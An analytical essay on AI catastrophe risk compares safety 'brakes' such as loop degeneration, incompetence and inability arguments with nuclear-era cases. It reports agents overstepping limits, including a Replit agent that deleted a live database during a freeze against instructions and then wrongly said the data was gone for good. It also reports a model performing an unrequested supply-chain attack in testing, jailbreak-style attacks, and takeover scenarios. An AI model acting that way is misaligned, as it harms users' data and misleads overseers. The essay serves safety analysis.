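Wang and colleagues also ran two loops for 20 rounds, using agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one loop, a questioner set problems for a solver, and both learned through rewards (reinforcement learning). In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in memory.

The researchers attacked the models with 50 harmful requests, using a method that searches for text to overcome refusals. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and a score from 1 to 5 measured how harmful the answers were. The researchers also tested truthfulness with 817 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as health and law.

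In the reinforcement-learning loop, the harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, attacks succeeded more often, and truthfulness fell. The memory loop became vulnerable more slowly but lost truthfulness faster.

A starting score of 3.6 means the attacks were already producing quite harmful answers before the loop began, so the experiment mostly measures how a weak defence became weaker. It also used only one model. It had no comparison loop with outside correction, so the decline may have come from rewarding skill alone rather than from isolation.

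The reinforcement-learning loop may not have been isolated. It followed the design in *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), which relies on a search engine over Wikipedia. Unless Wang and colleagues removed the search engine, the agents had a source of outside facts. That design rewards the solver only for matching the questioner's answer, so nothing in it would maintain the habit of refusing.

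The original design also stopped improving early. Yue and colleagues measured average accuracy on seven sets of questions after each of three iterations. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 30.4%, 31.9% and 32.6%, and one with 7 billion scored 36.6%, 37.2% and 36.0%. Further iterations brought little or no gain. If the loop with Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, the model may have kept losing safety long after it stopped gaining skill. Wang and colleagues did not report skill alongside safety, so their results cannot confirm this.

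The experiments show that safety can decline over many rounds when nobody corrects for it, which agrees with the other studies, but two loops with one small model are not enough to show that it always does. Wang and colleagues propose remedies, such as filtering the agents' output through an outside verifier and restoring an earlier version when the agents drift too far, but did not test them.

### Weak systems and weaker defences

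The skill an AI system needs to cause a catastrophe depends on how well people defend themselves. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that most catastrophe stories involve extremely capable AI because they assume fairly competent defenders. Against incompetent defenders, a system slightly above human level in a few fields might be enough. In one scenario, such systems work with human sympathisers to develop a dangerous virus. The work is slow and partly public, but the people who object have no power, and those in power are busy or think the concern is exaggerated.

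When defences weaken, attacks can succeed far more often even if the attacker is no more capable. Suppose an attack has to get past five independent defences. If each stops 80% of attacks, about 1 attack in 3,000 gets through. If each stops only 40%, about 1 in 13 does, which is 243 times as often. An inability argument based on the 1-in-3,000 figure would fail if the defences deteriorated.

The argument assumes that somebody, human or AI, wants to cause serious harm and can work towards it for a long time. It also assumes that institutions that make careless mistakes now would respond just as badly to a visible threat to many lives. The essay supports the second assumption with a list of blunders. At OpenAI, for example, a programming error reversed a training reward, so a model learned to produce the sexually explicit text it was supposed to avoid. The team was asleep and noticed only after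 training had finished. Such cases show that capable organisations can be careless, but they don't show how many faults people caught in time.

The best objections come from one reader, who argues that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without self-improving AI. Dangerous capabilities would probably grow without a sharp jump, giving people more time to react. AI research also depends on many things working, so a disaster could stall it by destroying chip factories or laboratories, yet leave many survivors. Another reader hopes that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful.

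These objections apply more strongly to the claim about extinction than to claims about lesser catastrophes, since a virus could kill millions even if no AI improved itself. But the essay gives little reason to fear a loop that has already degenerated, because the systems it describes can do original scientific work, which an agent that keeps repeating itself could not do. The argument is mainly a reason not to rely on incompetence or assume that a loop will degenerate before it completes something dangerous.

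### The Replit database

Documented losses from malfunctioning agents are far smaller. In July 2025, an agent made by the software development company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the technology investor Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

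The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. According to the technology blogger Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried to restore an earlier version anyway and got his data back. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's instructions already described the restore function and stated that it covered databases. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes Fast Company's description of the episode as "not a catastrophic software failure".

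Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, but nothing in these accounts suggests that its output had been degenerating. It had the permission and skill to delete the database, and it failed to follow an instruction. The saved version, rather than the agent's weakness, limited the damage. If Lemkin had believed the agent's advice, a temporary loss could have become permanent.

Similar accidents have happened elsewhere. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, deleted files belonging to a user who was only trying it out. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* reports that an internal agent at Meta posted inaccurate advice without approval. An employee followed the advice, which temporarily gave staff access to sensitive data they had no permission to see.

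### How accidents compare with runaway

None of these accidents came close to a catastrophe. The damage to Lemkin's database killed nobody and caused no further damage.

The harm from a runaway loop compounds, whereas the harm from separate accidents grows only in proportion to their number. Suppose people run a million agent sessions a day, one in 10,000 ends in an accident, and each accident costs $10,000. The total is $1 million a day, and it doubles only if the number of sessions doubles. If a loop causes $10,000 of damage on its first day and the daily damage doubles each day, it would pass $1 million a day after a week and $10 billion a day after 20 days if nothing stopped it.

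More accidents like Lemkin's would therefore be evidence that agents have too many permissions or too little judgement, but not that their gain is close to 1. Accidents, including the incoherent failures that Hägele and colleagues expect, can be terrible without spreading. An agent that controls a chemical plant could kill many people with one wrong command. A low gain offers no protection against this kind of harm, because its size depends on what the agent controls.

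A fault shared by many agents can also cause many accidents at once. In the example above, a faulty tool that caused an accident in 1% of sessions would produce 10,000 accidents in a day, as many as in 100 normal days. The losses would be about $100 million. New losses would stop once developers withdrew the tool, but a loop that copied itself could keep spreading from the computers it had already reached.

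## Other safety assumptions that something will fail before it matters

Long before anyone built an AI agent, people relied on dangerous processes failing before they could do serious harm. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb relied on any nuclear fire in the air going out by itself. AI developers have released models partly on the ground that the models lacked the skill to cause a catastrophe. Some assumptions of this kind held and others failed, and five questions help to explain the difference:

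1. Does the assumption rest on a law, or only on a record of past failures?
2. Does the brake get stronger or weaker as the process grows?
3. Does anyone gain by removing it?
4. Can anyone measure the margin, meaning the distance to the point where the brake fails?
5. Does it give warning before it fails?

The first question matters because a law, unlike a record, can cover conditions that nobody has tried.

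### The atmosphere that did not ignite

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released could heat the neighbouring air until that fused too. They needed to know whether such a reaction would sustain itself, which is the same question as whether a loop's gain exceeds 1.

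In August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. Hot electrons emit radiation, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. In the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they concluded that these losses "always overcompensate the gains". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, thinks the reasoning before the test was probably similar.

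Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch and that every reaction would release a large amount of energy. Even then, the energy losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains. The ratio was that low only above 100 billion degrees, a temperature no planned bomb could produce in enough air. Heating a larger volume would have added a further loss, because the escaping radiation would have collided with hot electrons and carried off more of their energy.

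This brake does well on most of the five questions. It rests on well-understood physics, its margin can be calculated, it gets stronger as the hot region grows, and nobody would gain by removing it. But a failure would have come without warning, and a record of harmless tests could not have replaced the calculation, because nobody would have survived to record a catastrophic one.

The physicists still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Similarly, a feedback loop with a gain below 1 dies out but might do serious damage first.

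The Nuclear Secrecy Blog gives another reason for confidence. Weapon designers later tried to start large fusion reactions and found that this took very specific arrangements. If experts struggle to remove a brake deliberately, it is unlikely to fail by accident. The same reasoning counts against relying on degeneration, because developers have deliberately built loops that stay productive, such as AlphaEvolve.

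In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what would have to be different for a nuclear fire to spread. They found that the oceans would ignite only if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons set them off. Such a bomb would have more than a million times the yield of the largest American test. Anyone who relies on a loop to degenerate could ask what would have to change for it to keep going. Many closed loops would keep going if they had a search tool or a set of tests.

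### The chance that the argument is wrong

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly decided that work should proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Nautilus traces the story to a 1959 magazine article. It adds that the scientists' estimate allegedly met the limit, but that nobody could confirm the estimate before the first explosion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure gives the chance of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full chance is

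P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. They consider a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw optimistic, because a statistical model of medical research suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received close scrutiny.

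If the ignition calculation had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed calculation left a 1% chance of ignition, the overall risk would have been about 13 in a million, more than four times Compton's limit. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, raised a similar worry about an underwater test in 1946, writing that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen in new territory.

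Ord and colleagues do not think this is hopeless, because two arguments that share no assumptions are less likely to both be wrong. The difficulty of starting fusion on purpose is partly a second argument of this kind.

Most of the risk in relying on degeneration is that the premises will turn out to be false. Zenil's theorem that closed loops collapse may hold without exception, but it does not apply to a loop that somebody has opened. If there is a 5% chance that a developer will open a particular loop, and 1% of opened loops run away, the risk that this loop will run away is one in 2,000 even if the theorem is certain.

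### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT), with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6, so the yield was at least twice the expected figure in all three accounts.

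The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to take part in the reaction and lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But the fast neutrons from fusion split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, which is an excellent fusion fuel. Slow neutrons hardly affect lithium-7, so it could have looked inert until fusion was under way.

Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, reaching three inhabited atolls, an American weather station and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom later died. The size of the explosion was only part of the cause. The organisers also misjudged the weather and had not evacuated the islands beforehand.

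Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the forecasts for the rest of the series, which show how unreliable the stated ranges were. All yields are in megatons.

| Test | Original estimate (range) | Estimate after Bravo (range) | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | none | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
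| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Four of the five results fell outside their original ranges. Koon was a fizzle, apparently because neutrons from its first stage heated the second too early. Someone who had seen only Koon might have concluded that such bombs tend to yield less than predicted. After Bravo, the designers raised their estimates and widened the ranges, and three of the four remaining results fell inside the new ranges.

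The calculation about the atmosphere also involved a nuclear reaction whose rate nobody knew. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set the unknown rate as high as they plausibly could, whereas Bravo's designers in effect set theirs close to zero. A developer who has not tested whether agents can copy themselves faces the same choice, and would repeat the mistake about lithium-7 by assuming that they can't because nobody has seen them do it.

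People also benefited from the failure of this brake. Romeo used cheap natural lithium, more than 90% of it lithium-7, and the design entered emergency service within months. The comparison with runaway AI is also weaker because a bomb contains a fixed amount of fuel. Bravo was 2.5 times as powerful as expected but could not keep growing, while a loop that copies itself may be able to find more computers.

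### Reactors that slow down as they heat up

Engineers design some brakes of this kind deliberately. A nuclear reactor at steady power runs a chain reaction with a gain of exactly 1, so each fission leads on average to one more. Engineers choose the fuel and coolant so that heating lowers the gain. As uranium-238 heats up, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting. In most reactors the water also expands as it warms, so it slows fewer neutrons to the speed at which they split uranium-235 most readily.

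For example, if each degree of heating lowers the gain by 0.00003 and a disturbance raises the gain from 1 to 1.003, the power stops growing once the fuel is 100 degrees hotter. The growth itself strengthens the brake, and engineers can measure the brake's strength at low power before they rely on it at high power.

In April 1986, engineers in Idaho tested this on an experimental reactor, EBR-II. They disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main cooling pumps at full power. The reactor's power fell by itself, without damaging the reactor. Later that month, a reactor at Chernobyl went out of control during a test. Steam forming in its cooling water could raise the gain, so the surge in power made more steam, which increased the power further. The design ran on cheap, lightly enriched uranium, which made this effect worse. After the accident, engineers enriched the fuel further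 in reactors of the same type. Even a brake based on physics can be missing if leaving it out saves money.

Feedback on the chain reaction does not prevent every disaster. Just after a shutdown, the radioactive material in the core still produces heat at about 6% of full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the chain reactions stopped when the earthquake struck, putting the gain far below 1, but three cores melted after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

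Developers could build similar feedback into AI loops. If agents share a fixed budget of $1,000, ten agents have $100 each but 1,000 agents have $1 each, so starting more agents becomes harder as their number grows. The comparison with uranium fails if agents can get money elsewhere, because uranium always follows physical laws. Without a fixed budget, the feedback in AI loops often encourages growth instead, because people give more money and computing power to loops that succeed.

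### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries use them. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain how AI developers could write one. The first type of argument they describe is inability, in which the developer argues that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

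To make this argument, a red team (people who look for ways to misuse a system) lists the strategies that could lead to disaster. It then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of those strategies could do. The developer trains the model on these tasks to bring out any hidden ability. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it cannot carry out the dangerous strategies.

The inference works only if the training brings out what the model can do and the model does not gain the missing ability during use. The red team must also be nearly as good at finding strategies as an attacker or the model itself. Clymer and colleagues list six steps. If a developer is 95% sure of each and the steps are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 74%.

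To allow for such errors, they recommend a margin of safety. The developer tests easier versions of a dangerous task, and if the model cannot do even those, small improvements are unlikely to make it dangerous. This margin can be measured, but it shrinks as models improve. Suppose a dangerous task takes a skilled person 16 hours and the model's time horizon is one hour. The gap is four doublings, which would take about 18 months at the pace METR measured during 2025.

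Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of inability arguments as "strong" and their scalability as "weak". An early model like GPT-2 clearly could not cause a catastrophe, but a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous ability, such as earning enough online to pay for more copies of itself. They expected developers to rely on inability first, then on outside controls, and then on evidence that the model behaves well.

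A good inability argument requires much more than observing that loops tend to degenerate. Its supporters have to train the model to succeed and search for the best tools an attacker might add. Kong and colleagues seriously tried to restore variety to closed conversations, but they did not give the agents a goal and a way to check progress, which is the change most likely to work.

### From "unable" to "cannot rule out"

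Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model rates "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, which it described as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI released with a High rating in cybersecurity, also as a precaution, according to the model's system card.

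A precautionary rating means that the developer can no longer defend the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, not that anyone has seen the model use it. These ratings show that developers have stopped relying on inability arguments, but counting them as demonstrated abilities would overstate how often those arguments have proved false.

In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. That was about seven months after the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex.

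Some of the evidence from these months concerns demonstrated ability, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. In September The Next Web reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, against targets outside the scope of the task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The test was a simulation, so the percentages may not carry over to real targets.

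By June 2026, Anthropic could no longer use the inability argument for one type of chemical and biological harm, but still used it for another. In its system card that month for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model had reached one chemical and biological threshold but not a higher one, which concerns novel weapons.

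Inability arguments can fail safely if developers add controls while they are still unsure what a model can do, which is the purpose of precautionary ratings. This safeguard is weakened because companies largely set the thresholds and judge their own models. Serious harm can also occur before a model gets the highest rating, as the break-in at Hugging Face did before OpenAI raised its cyber rating to Critical.

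### Novices in the laboratory

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for people with little training, so it depends partly on how much a beginner can do in a laboratory. Many have assumed that novices cannot carry out dangerous biology because it takes manual skills that are hard to learn from a text.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without technical guidance on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing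 cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Before the trial, experts and forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, so for models of that period the brake worked better than expected. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse.

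The trial cannot show that AI made no difference. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

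A modest advantage at each stage of a project can compound. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five stages, it would make overall success more than five times as likely (1.4^5 ≈ 5.4).

Nine of the novices, about 6%, completed the core tasks without expert help, and more than half of those nine did so without AI, so the claim that novices cannot do such work is too strong. However, the trial was easier than a real project in some ways. The laboratory was already equipped, the researchers supplied the materials, and participants did not have to join the steps into one continuous process. It was harder in other ways, because everyone worked alone for a limited time and had only four hours of training in using AI.

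Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Better models, clearer instructions and laboratory robots could each weaken the brake, and honest students and scientists would welcome all three. Measuring how much it had weakened would require repeated trials.

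### Cautious users and reckless developers

Poor reliability can also act as a brake because people won't trust unreliable systems with important work, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Developers of self-driving cars improved them by collecting data on the road, but this took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how far they could expand each round of testing. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm, partly because regulators insist on caution.

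This brake has a good record, but it depends on people being willing to wait, and reckless developers by definition are not. Some people take comfort in the thought that the most reckless companies will also be the most incompetent and will fail before they build anything dangerous.

Carelessness does sometimes stop a company. OceanGate ignored repeated safety warnings about its submersible and ended its operations after the vessel imploded in 2023, killing its chief executive and four others. An AI developer too careless to check its results may also waste its computing budget on failed training runs.

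Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, reject the claim that the most reckless AI companies will naturally be the most incompetent. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a web page that accompanies their book, they reply that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down known flaws in a flight control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both are still very large companies. As an example from AI, they cite a July 2025 headline reporting that Elon Musk's company xAI had won a US Defense Department contract even though a version of its chatbot was calling itself Hitler.

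These examples refute the claim that recklessness always goes with incompetence, but they do not show how often it does, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose companies that had survived. As with loops, though, one exception is enough to defeat the safety assumption. Suppose five reckless developers each have an independent one in five chance of reaching the frontier. The chance that at least one gets there is about 67%. If recklessness makes each of them only a third as likely to succeed, the chance is still about 29%.

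The penalties in these cases also came late. Volkswagen cheated for about seven years, and Boeing's failures became widely known only after people had died. Even if the market eventually punishes recklessness, it does not prevent the harm done before then.

A reckless developer does not need to be good at everything. It can download a capable model that somebody else trained, or hire skilled engineers who are under pressure to hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even the more cautious AI companies reckless, because their safety plans are vague and they change their commitments when they cannot meet them. If they are right, reckless companies can already compete, though many people inside those companies would dispute the label.

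### How degeneration and incompetence compare

The first two questions have different answers for degeneration and incompetence. In a closed loop, degeneration follows from a law and gets stronger as outside information shrinks, so it resembles the brake on a fire in the atmosphere. The assumption of incompetence is based on models' past performance and weakens with each new generation, like the inability arguments that developers have begun to give up.

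Both brakes compare badly with the physical ones on the third question. Nobody had a reason to make the air burn, but almost everyone who builds or buys AI agents wants them to be reliable and to learn from their results. Many people are therefore working to remove both brakes, usually without thinking about runaway.

Researchers can track how fast a closed loop loses variety, but they can't use that rate to predict how soon somebody will open the loop, and the loop gives no warning when that happens. Rising average scores give some warning that an AI is becoming more competent, but they can miss the one skill that a dangerous task requires.

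The table brings the answers together. "Growth" covers size, heat, number of copies and skill.

| Assumption and outcome so far | Law or record? | Effect of growth | Does anyone gain by removing it? | Measurable margin? | Warning before failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb cannot ignite the air (held) | Law, with unknown rates set high | Stronger with volume, weaker with temperature | No | Yes | No |
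| Lithium-7 stays inert in a bomb (failed) | Neither; an untested assumption | Weaker | Yes, cheaper fuel | Estimated, but wrongly | No |
| Heat slows a reactor (held where engineers designed for it) | Law, applied through design | Stronger | Sometimes, through cheaper designs | Yes | Usually, from tests at low power |
| A model is unable to cause a catastrophe (no longer defended for some harms) | Record of failed tests | Weaker | Yes | Partly | Often, if tests keep up |
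| Novices cannot do dangerous laboratory work (mostly held in mid-2025) | Record, mainly one large trial | Weaker with better models and tools | Yes | Roughly | Only if researchers repeat the trials |
| Reckless developers are too incompetent to matter (clear exceptions in other industries) | Record | Weaker with money and borrowed models | Yes | No | Often only after harm |
| Closed loops degenerate (held in most tests) | Law, while the loop stays closed | Stronger as outside information shrinks | Yes | Partly | None if somebody opens the loop |
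| Agents are too unreliable to run away (weakening) | Record | Weaker | Yes | Up to the length of the longest tests | On average, but not for every task |
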